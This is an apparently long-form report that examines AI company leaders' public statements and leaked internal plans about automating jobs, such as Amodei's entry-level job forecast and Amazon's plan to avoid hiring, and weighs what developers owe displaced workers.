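# AI Developers' Public and Leaked Statements About Automating Jobs, and Their Responsibility to Workers

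## AI developers, job displacement and the meaning of social responsibility

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

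Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are among a small group of companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, read documents and, increasingly, carry out long pieces of office work with little supervision. Several of these companies' leaders have said publicly that such models may eliminate many jobs. This section is about what the companies owe to the people whose jobs they expect to disappear. "Social responsibility" usually means what a company owes to people other than its owners, beyond obeying the law. One possible duty that gets particular attention is planning for gradual adaptation, so that workers can change occupation, retrain or retire over years and fewer of them lose their jobs suddenly.

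The scale of job losses is disputed. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts the prominent views into three loose camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei, expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within roughly a decade. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the same kind of change to take several decades. The "excited", such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it eliminates. Tawil traces the dispute to disagreements over how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and employers will adopt it, and over how many new jobs will appear. Both disagreements matter for responsibility. If the patient camp is right, much of the adaptation may happen without planning.

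### Developers and deployers

A developer, or lab, builds general-purpose AI models. A deployer is an organisation that uses AI in its own work, such as an insurer, a hospital or a supermarket chain. Some companies are both, including Amazon, which builds models and employs a very large workforce whose tasks those models might do. Axios is a deployer, since its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before the company approves the position.

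A developer chooses what to build, when to release it and what to charge, while a deployer chooses whether to buy it, which tasks to hand over, and whether to cut staff, retrain them or expand. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats exposure (what AI could do), adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment as separate stages. A developer has most control over exposure and some influence over adoption, through price and marketing. When an insurance clerk loses a job to software, the insurer dismisses the clerk. The developer can truthfully say that it dismissed no one, but that defence is weaker if its chief executive publicly predicted the dismissal.

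Displacement means the loss of a worker's job or earnings because a machine now does the work. It can begin without layoffs. Axios sketched a sequence in which firms stop opening new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace staff with AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks). The second step shrinks the workforce even if a firm never reaches the third.

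### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A job is a bundle of tasks, so software can do one of them without doing the whole job. Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other scans, are the standard example. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Yet demand for radiologists later reached an all-time high, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Slashdot's summary of that article, *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, reports that in 2025 American training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before, and average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

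Part of the explanation is that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and most of the rest on patients, teaching and administration. Adoption was also slow. Fewer than half of radiologists used AI at all, and some models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate outside the original hospitals.

Software that speeds up radiologists' work could either raise or lower the number of radiologists hospitals need. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it halves the time spent reading images, which is 36% of the work, and that the rest of the work grows in proportion to the number of scans. Each scan then takes 18% less labour. If doctors order as many scans as before, hospitals need 18% fewer radiologists. If cheaper, quicker scanning leads doctors to order about 22% more, hospitals need the same number (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22), and with any larger increase they have to hire.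 Actual caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which attributed part of the increase to AI tools that had made imaging cheaper and faster. Because many radiologists don't use AI, this doesn't test the calculation, but it does show that demand can grow by the amount required.

When something becomes cheaper to produce, people may buy so much more of it that total use of the input rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) applies this idea to occupations that AI affects heavily. It notes that bank branches with cash machines went on to employ more tellers, though the tellers had to learn different skills.

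Automation can just as well reduce employment. Tawil imagines a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Productivity rises but employment falls, since cheaper checkouts don't lead customers to buy more groceries. Tawil's historical example is hand-weaving in the early nineteenth century, where wages and employment fell sharply after the mechanised loom spread. Weaving was also most of a weaver's job, so workers had few other tasks to expand into.

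Researchers try to summarise this with a measure called exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. In a well-known early study that Tawil cites, a team from OpenAI, the Wharton School and the Centre for the Governance of AI estimated that OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, could speed up more than half of the tasks of over 46% of workers, after allowing for software that others were likely to build around it. Such figures are closer to an upper bound on what firms could automate, though people often read them as forecasts of job losses. They include tasks where AI helps a worker (augmentation) as well as tasks it does in the worker's place (automation). *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes exposure as a technological possibility that predicts neither adoption nor job loss.

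An average exposure score also leaves out the order of a job's tasks. Suppose two jobs each have ten steps, and AI can do five of them. In one job those five come in a row, so an employer can automate them together and combine the remaining steps into fewer jobs. In the other they alternate with steps that need a person, so the work keeps returning to a person. Both jobs score 50%. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in the usual method of averaging over tasks, and adds that the expertise needed for the remaining tasks may predict wages and employment better than the list of automated ones. A study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries, described in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), supports this. It distinguished automation that raises the expertise a job needs from automation that lowers it, and only the second kind predicted stagnant wages and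 lost jobs. If software does the hard part of a job and leaves the easy part, many more people can do the job, so each worker is easier to replace.

None of this proves that jobs are safe. The radiologist keeps the job because software does only some of its tasks, but developers say they worry about systems that would do nearly all of them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* that, as of July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had found no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue for which Claude, the company's model, handled every task, as measured by its use.

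### Four kinds of statement

Executives talk about AI and jobs in several ways that are easy to confuse. The sentences below are invented, and all concern the same clerks.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | What the speaker must answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "By 2030 AI will do the work of half the country's claims clerks." | Whether it comes true by 2030 |
| Warning | "AI may take over most claims work in a few years, so governments should fund retraining now." | Whether there was good reason to fear it |
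| Goal | "We are building a system that does everything a claims clerk does." | The result, if the company succeeds |
| Sales pitch | "Buy our claims agent and run the department with ten people instead of forty." | The use that customers make of the product |

How far a developer can be held to a statement depends on whether it was a warning, a forecast, a goal or a sales pitch. A warning can turn out false and still have been right to give, especially if people acted on it, but a forecast is judged by whether it comes true. A goal implies much more responsibility than either, because the speaker intends the outcome, while a forecaster may only expect it. A company that markets its product as a way to save on wages can hardly claim later that it didn't know customers would cut staff.

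Real statements can be hard to classify as forecasts, warnings or promotion. Amodei gave Axios the numbers and dates of a forecast, but he said only what "could" happen and presented his remarks as a warning, saying that producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Axios pointed out that he had also spent that day onstage promoting the capabilities of Anthropic's models. Amodei acknowledged the contradiction and mentioned critics who tell him he is just hyping his product.

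In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards said that the loudest talk of a permanently idle class comes from AI founders, and suggested that some of it comes from being "a little high on your own supply". She may well be right about the motive, but that doesn't settle whether the prediction is true. Founders who say their product will replace millions of people can be advertising it and also honestly fear that it will.

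### Three views of social responsibility

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman held that a manager is an employee of the company's owners and must run it as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the rules. He counted both law and "ethical custom" among those rules, and did not allow deception or fraud.

On the stakeholder view, managers must also weigh the interests of other people the company affects, such as employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours. Zingales, in *Friedman’s Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the dispute between the two positions back at least to an exchange between Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd in the *Harvard Law Review* in the early 1930s. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of American chief executives, switched to the stakeholder side and publicly rejected the primacy of shareholder value, as Meaghe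 noted in the *Financial Times*.

On a third view, a company that announces a mission has made a promise and must keep it, whatever other companies do. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit.

The three views differ on what the developer owes the claims clerks. On Friedman's view, the developer may sell the software and owes the clerks nothing special, so long as it competes honestly. The stakeholder view seems more favourable to the clerks, but they work for the insurer, which is the developer's customer. Stakeholder theories grew up around a firm's own employees and neighbours, and it is unclear whether they cover a customer's staff. On the mission view, the answer depends on how the developer words its mission. A promise to benefit "humanity" clearly covers both the clerks and everyone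 who would pay less for insurance.

Boise State's *Who is Milton Friedman*, a chapter in a business ethics textbook, warns that people may exaggerate the distance between Friedman and the stakeholder theorists. Friedman also allowed for something like the mission view. He accepted that owners may set up a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, and that its manager's job is then to provide that service rather than earn a profit. On his view, what an AI company's managers should do therefore depends largely on what its owners have asked for.

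### How much weight each source bears

Most of what outsiders know about developers' thinking comes from interviews, essays and talks, where the speaker picks the audience and often the timing. Amodei went to Axios hoping to jar the government and other AI companies into preparing. A year later, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he was "changing the narrative". The article appeared on the day he attended Anthropic's briefing on financial services in New York. That timing is a reason to compare what an executive tells different audiences before treating any one interview as a settled belief. It doesn't show on its own that Amodei softened the message for customers, and by June he was again talking of lasting job loss. A chief executive also doesn't speak for everyone at the company. Lichtenberg reported that McCrory wrote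 in July that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment.

Layoff announcements need similar care. Edwards pointed out to Platformer that a firm may cut staff for several reasons, such as over-hiring in the pandemic, and then name AI in the press release because investors reward it. She added that the firm itself might not know which reason mattered most.

A leak is a document, message or recording that becomes public without the consent of the organisation it came from. Because it was not made for the public, it can reveal what managers planned while their spokesmen said something milder in public. But it is partial, because somebody chose which pages to release. A leaked slide may also record one team's proposal that senior managers later turned down, and managers who want a budget have an incentive to promise large savings in internal documents.

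Companies word securities filings more carefully. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the S-1, the form that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells stock to the public. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) reports that Anthropic's S-1, which became public in October 2026, devotes 69,800 words, about 30% of its length, to risks, including job displacement.

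Under that liability, though, a company faces penalties for omitting a risk and hardly any for including one, so the listing of job displacement is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think it is. The liability is to investors, and Chakravorti complains that the filing treats each harm as a possible cost to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that opponents in court could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI. An executive who publicly predicts mass job losses may therefore be supplying evidence for a future plaintiff, which is some reason to think that such predictions are not pure salesmanship.

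Lying carries the heaviest personal penalty when done under oath, since a witness who knowingly lies risks prosecution for perjury. Sworn testimony is most useful as evidence of what people did, wrote and knew at the time. It is much less useful on the future of work, because witnesses can only offer opinions about employment in 2030, and they mostly answer only the questions lawyers think to ask.

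## What company leaders have said in public about job losses

Amodei's warning of May 2025 is the most quoted, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke earlier. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its rivals would have an AI that could work as "a sort of mid-level engineer". According to Axios, he added that this would eventually reduce the need for people to do such work. His prediction covered one occupation, and its deadline, less than a year away, applied only to what the software could do. He gave no date for the fall in jobs. Executives' statements differ so much in scope, deadline and confidence that it takes care to tell whether two executives disagree, or whether one has contradicted himself.

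### Forecasts from May 2025 to February 2026

Axios published Amodei's forecast on 28 May 2025. The sentence about half of entry-level white-collar jobs is the reporters' paraphrase, and "bloodbath", which later headlines attributed to Amodei, comes from Axios' own headline. The only unemployment figure in quotation marks is from his sketch of one possible future, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He gave no probability. His window of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the forecast can't be called false until it closes, though it may come to look more or less likely before then.

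For unemployment to reach 20%, the top of Amodei's range, heavy losses among experienced or manual workers seem necessary too. If unemployment starts at 4%, close to the American rate, and everyone who loses an entry-level office job keeps looking for work and finds none, the lost jobs must equal 6% of the labour force for unemployment to reach 10%. If those are half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, such jobs must make up 12% of the labour force, which is plausible. For unemployment to reach 20%, they would have to make up 32%, which is hard to believe.

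Later writers have often exaggerated Amodei's forecast. Mousicos (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs*, reported it as half of all white-collar jobs, though she noted that entry-level roles would suffer most. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, omitted "entry-level". In June 2026, Mousicos (2026) wrote in *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* that Amodei had predicted AI could eliminate every white-collar job. Readers who saw only that last version would think he has retreated much further from his forecast than he has.

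Two of Amodei's researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, did say something close to the inflated version. They told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that AI could soon automate all white-collar jobs if companies had "the right kinds of data". Mousicos reported that June that Douglas expected a "drop in white-collar workers" within two to five years even if AI progress slowed, and that Bricken agreed. Fortune (2025) highlighted their warning of a "pretty terrible decade" in which AI automates office work while robotics lags behind. The lag presumably matters because office workers would lose their pay before robots made food, housing and other physical goods much cheaper.

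Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more optimistic about the long run. In June 2025 he told his brother Jack on the podcast *Uncapped* that "a lot of jobs will go away", but added that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he was "not a believer that that ever runs out". He had made the same argument in a September 2024 essay, where he imagined how astonishing today's prosperity would look to a lamplighter. In the passage Rogelberg quotes from *Uncapped*, Altman didn't say how many jobs would go, when they would go, or whose they would be.

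The best-known dissenter is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the company that sells developers most of their chips. In 2025, as Mousicos reported, he expected AI to affect every job but thought workers were more likely to be replaced by colleagues who use AI well than by AI itself. That leaves open how many workers would remain. If one clerk with good software does the work of three, two clerks still lose their jobs. By May 2026, Rogelberg was summarising Huang's position as a belief that AI won't change the number of jobs at all, which does contradict Amodei's view.

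Amodei kept repeating his forecast. In November 2025, he discussed the threat to consultants, lawyers and financial analysts on the television programme *60 Minutes*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he repeated the 50% figure in January 2026, both at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in a long essay. In the essay's passage on job losses, which Axios quoted, he used the verb "disrupt", which covers jobs that change as well as jobs that disappear.

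In that essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei also gave a reason why this wave of automation might differ from earlier ones. He called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". A weaver who lost work to a loom could in principle move to a job that needed different skills, but a machine that can learn most mental skills may soon be able to do the new job too. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026), Amodei expected AI to displace less skilled workers first and then more skilled ones, perhaps leaving a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. All of this depended on AI progress continuing at its recent pace, which he said was "not certain".

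Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest timeline for office work in general. In February 2026 he said that white-collar tasks, such as those of lawyers and accountants, "will be fully automated" in 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. He said "will" where Amodei said "could", but he was talking about tasks and didn't predict how many accountants firms would employ.

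### Mechanize and the goal of full automation

Replacing human labour is the stated purpose of the founders of Mechanize, a startup that launched in April 2025. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, quoted the company's aim from its website: to "enable the full automation of the economy". The company called the possible market "absurdly large", citing total earnings of about $18 trillion a year for American workers and about $60 trillion for workers worldwide.

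The $18 trillion annual wage bill is much too high as an estimate of revenue, because no employer would pay as much for software as for the staff it replaces. If Mechanize automated all American work and charged a tenth of the wages, it would take in $1.8 trillion a year, and the other $16.2 trillion would go to employers or, through lower prices, to their customers. But the figure shows the company's intent unusually clearly, since Mechanize counts the money that workers now earn as the market.

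Tamay Besiroglu, one of the founders, told TechCrunch that wages would rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform". He also said that even if wages fell, people also receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare. His first argument could hold only during the transition, because the company's goal is full automation, which would leave no roles that AI cannot perform. The second is more consistent with that goal, but dividends go to people who own shares. A claims clerk without savings would depend on government welfare, which the company can't promise.

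Mechanize's launch drew a lot of abuse, but most of the complaints Dyos quoted were about AI safety and Epoch AI's research rather than jobs. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and two of its other researchers joined him at Mechanize. Holly Elmore, executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, called him "a traitor" to the effort to keep the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic suspected that Epoch's research had been helping companies build more capable models. Dyos also reported that economists and policy experts had criticised such startups over the danger of mass unemployment, and that investors had welcomed the startups.

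In its economic policy framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote, "We are not seeking job displacement", and said that it was working to prevent or minimise it. It also acknowledged that some displacement might be an unavoidable result of the technology, and that AI might become "a general substitute for human labor". Mechanize is pursuing an outcome that Anthropic only considers possible, but this difference gives workers little comfort if both companies sell the same capability. Anthropic's stated aim also gives people a reason to ask what it has done to minimise displacement.

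### The change of tone in May and June 2026

In May 2026 several executives began to sound more hopeful. Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were now "admitting they were wrong" and credited David Solomon, chief executive of Goldman Sachs, with having doubted the job apocalypse all along. In June, Mousicos included Suleyman among those admitting error. Judging by their earlier and later statements, Altman had partly changed his position, Suleyman had changed his more than he admitted, and Amodei had hardly changed his.

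On 26 May, Altman told Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs "by now", and he was "delighted to be wrong". He defended having raised the risk, however, and added that "it still may" come about. He withdrew his view of how quickly jobs would go, but nothing he told Comyn contradicts his June 2025 statement that many jobs would go and that people would find new things to do. "Reversal" is fair for the near term, but it suggests that Altman had once predicted permanent mass unemployment, and his remarks on *Uncapped* were closer to the opposite.

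One of Altman's reasons was weak. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, then gone back to writing them himself because "we really do care about our interactions with people". He said this had changed his view of how AI would affect jobs. But people who write to Altman want to hear from him in particular, while few customers care whether a particular clerk, or any person, approves their insurance claim.

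Amodei's supposed reversal came at Anthropic's New York briefing on 5 May, where he sat beside Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill the working day, making people about ten times as productive. He connected this with the Jevons paradox and with Amdahl's law, a computer science rule that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If a person must still do a tenth of the work, the job can be done at most ten times as fast.

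This apparent promise that jobs will survive depends on a very large rise in demand. When each unit of output needs a tenth of the labour, employment stays level only if customers buy ten times as much. If they buy five times as much, which would be an extraordinary boom in most trades, half of the jobs disappear. Amodei's remarks in New York are therefore consistent with his 2025 forecast.

At the same event, he also gave a reason to doubt the optimistic reading. He said AI is "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that putting an economy under unusual strain might bring "this big disruption". As Lichtenberg observed, demand takes time to grow and workers take time to retrain, so a faster technology could put people out of work before the new demand arrives.

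Five weeks later, on 10 June, Amodei published an essay on his own website that went further than his 2025 forecast. According to Business Today (2026), he raised the possibility that AI will go on causing "significant enduring job loss", perhaps because of "an intrinsic property of the technology". In 2025 he had said when unemployment might rise but not how long it would last. Now he was suggesting that some of it might never reverse. He also worried that early efforts to respond were at least a year behind AI's progress. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that he wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom" but wanted governments and companies to have "the best chance to adapt and respond".

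虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview that appeared on 18 June, reports that Amodei repeated his forecast that AI may replace large numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within one to five years. In the same interview, he urged companies to avoid mass unemployment by doing more with the same resources. This suggests that he changed his emphasis in May but never gave up the forecast.

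Suleyman presented his change as a clarification. On a podcast released on 8 June, he said AI would help office workers with their tasks and that he didn't expect it to take over whole roles. He had spoken of tasks in February, so he is right that he never predicted the end of accountancy. But he had said those tasks would be "fully automated", which means that nobody would be left doing them. He has therefore taken back much of his original claim, and it is unclear whether he still stands by the 12 to 18 months.

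Anthropic's other public statement that May was much more pessimistic. On 25 May, the day before Altman spoke to Comyn, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, a formal letter of teaching. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour "at very large scale", and that supporting the displaced would then be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". He gave no number or date, and calling something a "real possibility" committed him to very little. He was more specific about geography. A handful of wealthy countries develop nearly all AI, and Olah said that no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with the rest of the world. Even a generous programme for American clerks would not help workers displaced in other countries,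 such as call-centre staff in Manila.

Olah also warned that every leading developer, including the one he helped found, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, the race to stay at the research frontier, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and he asked for outside critics whom those incentives could not influence. His warning is a reason to be cautious about developers' forecasts, whether they predict many job losses or few.

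Olah said that very large job displacement was possible, and Altman said that it had been slower than he expected and might still come. The two statements are compatible, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* presented the speeches as the work of "warring camps".

### Statements since July 2026

The sharpest disagreement appeared inside Anthropic in July 2026, when McCrory, its head of economics, wrote that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher" within a year. His forecast is easier to check than most from people at AI developers because it concerns a published statistic and has a date. It doesn't directly contradict Amodei's 2025 forecast, which covers almost three more years after July 2027, but it does make an early rise in unemployment look unlikely. However, according to Lichtenberg, McCrory accepts that standard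 economic models allow for the kind of explosive change Amodei fears if AI begins to automate innovation itself.

In September Anthropic published an economic model of the United States in 2030. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) describes three scenarios, which range from barely perceptible change to an unprecedented boom. In one of them output grows by 15% a year and almost one in five office workers has no job. Amodei had described a similar combination to Axios sixteen months earlier, but with a fifth of everyone out of work, which is a larger group. The scenarios show what might happen under different assumptions, so the worst of the three should not be read as Anthropic's prediction. That same month Amodei told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), "We need to slow down". He was talking about the risks of AI in general,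 so the remark is poor evidence for his views on employment.

Tao Lin, who works on the safety of Anthropic's models, has made the most extreme forecast. In an interview with Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, on 15 November, he said it was "very likely that pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, reported that Lin expected this within "mere months". That seems to combine two predictions with different dates. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026), Lin expected AI to match or beat the best human experts in almost every field by the end of 2027, but thought mass unemployment that year was very unlikely. Even if AI can do most mental work, replacing people in the physical economy would take huge numbers of robots and automated factories,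 which take time to build.

Lin described workers losing their present jobs, moving briefly to other occupations, losing those too, and then depending on the state. If he is right, retraining would keep people employed for only a few more years, so a plan for gradual adaptation would also have to provide a lasting income.

Wilkins suspected that Lin had a financial motive, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, its employees hold stock, and frightening talk makes the product sound powerful. The financial interest is real, but Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* (2026) reports that in the same interview Lin urged companies to cut their pace of research to a quarter, which he would be unlikely to do if he were trying to raise the share price. His forecast was personal, not Anthropic's position. A better reason for doubt is that Lin, however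 sincere, may belong to an unrepresentative group. People who expect AI to become enormously powerful are more likely to take jobs at companies trying to build it, and perhaps more likely still to work on its safety.

Articles also keep repeating old remarks under new dates. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 25 November 2026) opens with Amodei's warning that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level white-collar workers within five years. This adds nothing to his May 2025 forecast and omits the figure of one half. Someone who read only that opening would put the deadline at November 2031, eighteen months later than the original. If the five years restarted with every article, the forecast could never be proved wrong, so the table below counts from the first time each speaker made the claim.

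| Speaker | When and where | What the speaker expected | Deadline | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | January 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | AI able to do a mid-level engineer's coding | End of 2025 | "Probably" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 28 May 2025, Axios | Loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | "Could" |
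| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, Anthropic | 2025, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Fewer white-collar workers | 2027 to 2030 | Predicted, even if AI progress slows |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | June 2025, *Uncapped* | Loss of "a lot of jobs", with new work to follow | None | "Will" |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | Full automation of white-collar tasks | February to August 2027 | "Will", weakened in June 2026 |
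| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | By May 2026 | No change in the number of jobs | None | Stated as a belief |
| Chris Olah, Anthropic | 25 May 2026, the Vatican | Displacement of labour "at very large scale" | None | "A real possibility" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 26 May 2026, interview with Matt Comyn | Slower losses than he had expected | None | "It still may" happen |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 June 2026, essay | Significant and enduring job loss | None | "May" |
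| Peter McCrory, Anthropic | July 2026, essay on X | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | "I don't expect" |
| Tao Lin, Anthropic | 15 November 2026, Palisade Research | Nearly all people unemployable | None, but not in 2027 | "Very likely" |

Nobody in the table gave a numerical probability for job losses. "Could" can mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and a government deciding how much to spend on retraining would want to know which. An executive who feels a duty to warn people could warn them much better by giving a number.

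### Why the tone changed

Altman says he changed his position because the evidence changed, and some findings support that explanation. Rogelberg cited the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no significant change in the mix of occupations since late 2022. Axios reported a finding by Stanford researchers that unemployment had risen since 2023 mainly in the industries least exposed to AI. However, technology companies had announced more than 115,000 layoffs by May 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and some of the companies named AI as a cause.

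How much a year without mass job losses should change a forecaster's mind depends on when the forecaster expected them. One forecaster might give mass job losses a 50% chance and think that, if they come, they are equally likely to start in any of the next five years. After one year without them, that forecaster should lower the chance to about 44%. A second forecaster might also start at 50% but think that the losses, if they come, have an 80% chance of appearing in the first year. After the same year, the second forecaster should drop to about 17%. Altman resembles the second forecaster because he had expected visible losses "by now", so his retreat makes sense. Amodei resembles the first because he had allowed up to five years. He had little reason to retreat after one year, and by June he clearly hadn't. New data explains even less of Suleyman's change, since he softened his claim four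 months into a window of 12 to 18 months.

Rogelberg's headline suggested another cause, the coming share sales. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and a company may not want investors to see it as destroying the middle class. But critics have used the same motive to explain the opposite behaviour. Mousicos wrote in 2025 that frightening forecasts might attract investment by making Anthropic's products sound powerful, and Wilkins said much the same about Lin. If a share sale can explain both reassuring and alarming statements, it explains neither very well. The timing also fits this explanation poorly, since Olah gave his speech and Amodei published his June essay while Anthropic was moving towards its sale, and Lin spoke only days before it. Suleyman works for Microsoft, which has had public shareholders for decades.

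A more careful version of the theory still fits some of this evidence. Investors and corporate customers may want to hear both that AI is immensely powerful and that it won't cause a political backlash against its buyers. Saying that AI makes a worker ten times as productive satisfies both wishes. Amodei told the financial press in New York just that, though he may also have believed it.

Public hostility is the third possible explanation. Altman told Comyn that people had accused him of "fear mongering". Lichtenberg suggested in May that the "bloodbath" talk was hurting Anthropic politically while the company was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing difficult regulators. Pressure was coming from both American parties. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, had predicted in 2025 that AI's effect on jobs would be a major issue in the 2028 election. Altman had recently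 met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies, and Trump said on the day of Amodei's June essay that he would talk to AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Parts of Anthropic's framework read like a reply to an accusation. The company wrote that "we are on the side of people" and that it takes "no satisfaction" in contributing to the problem.

Hostility probably affected how these companies talked, but executives can respond to it differently. Altman and Suleyman reassured people that their jobs were safe, while in June Amodei repeated the warning and offered money. Hostility therefore helps explain why everyone began addressing the subject so carefully, but it is less useful for explaining who became more optimistic.

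For Amodei, the audience explains more than any of these. Between 5 May and 10 June, he or Olah spoke about work to financiers, the Church and policymakers. The financiers heard mostly about productivity, the Church about a moral duty to displaced workers, and the policymakers about lasting job loss and a basic income. These messages are compatible, and speakers normally choose what to stress. But Amodei had told Axios that AI producers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and by that standard the people who most need the warning are those who decide whether to cut staff, many of whom work for Anthropic's customers. He did give them a version of it in New York, saying that companies can do "the same thing with less resources", which "leads to things like layoffs", or do more with what they have, which "requires creativity".

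## What leaked documents and recordings show

Executives who adjust their message for bankers, clergy and policymakers presumably also speak differently to their colleagues. Since May 2025, reporters have obtained some of what was said inside Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, and an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described its plans on a podcast. Most of this material concerns the companies' own staff, so it is better evidence of how they behave as deployers of AI than of what they expect their products to do to other people's jobs.

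### Amazon's plan to avoid hiring

In October 2025 The New York Times published *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, which drew on interviews and internal strategy documents from the previous year. The documents included the formal plans of a department of more than 3,000 people that develops most of Amazon's robots. The automation team expected Amazon to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it sold. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations. In 2024 executives told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce, now almost 1.2 million, from growing even though they expected to sell twice as many products by 2033. Without the robots, Amazon would have to hire more than 600,000 more people.

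Under the plan, Amazon's total workforce stays level, because the company sells twice as many products and each needs about half as much labour. The word "replace" in the headline wrongly suggests that 600,000 people would lose their jobs. A dismissed worker loses a wage that the household already depends on, but can at least ask for notice or severance pay. When a company avoids hiring, its current staff keep their wages, and the loss falls on people it would otherwise have hired, who are owed no severance because nobody can say for certain who they are.

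The Times found one person who may be among them. A 28-year-old man living near Amazon's warehouse in Stone Mountain, Georgia, had passed the first screening for a job there but then saw no listing for five months, even though he was using a tool that refreshed the hiring website every ten seconds. Amazon was refitting the warehouse, which had about 4,000 workers, and an internal analysis projected that it would then process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer employees. The company planned no layoffs and would let the number fall as people left. If 30% of the staff left each year (a hypothetical figure) and were not replaced, that would take a year.

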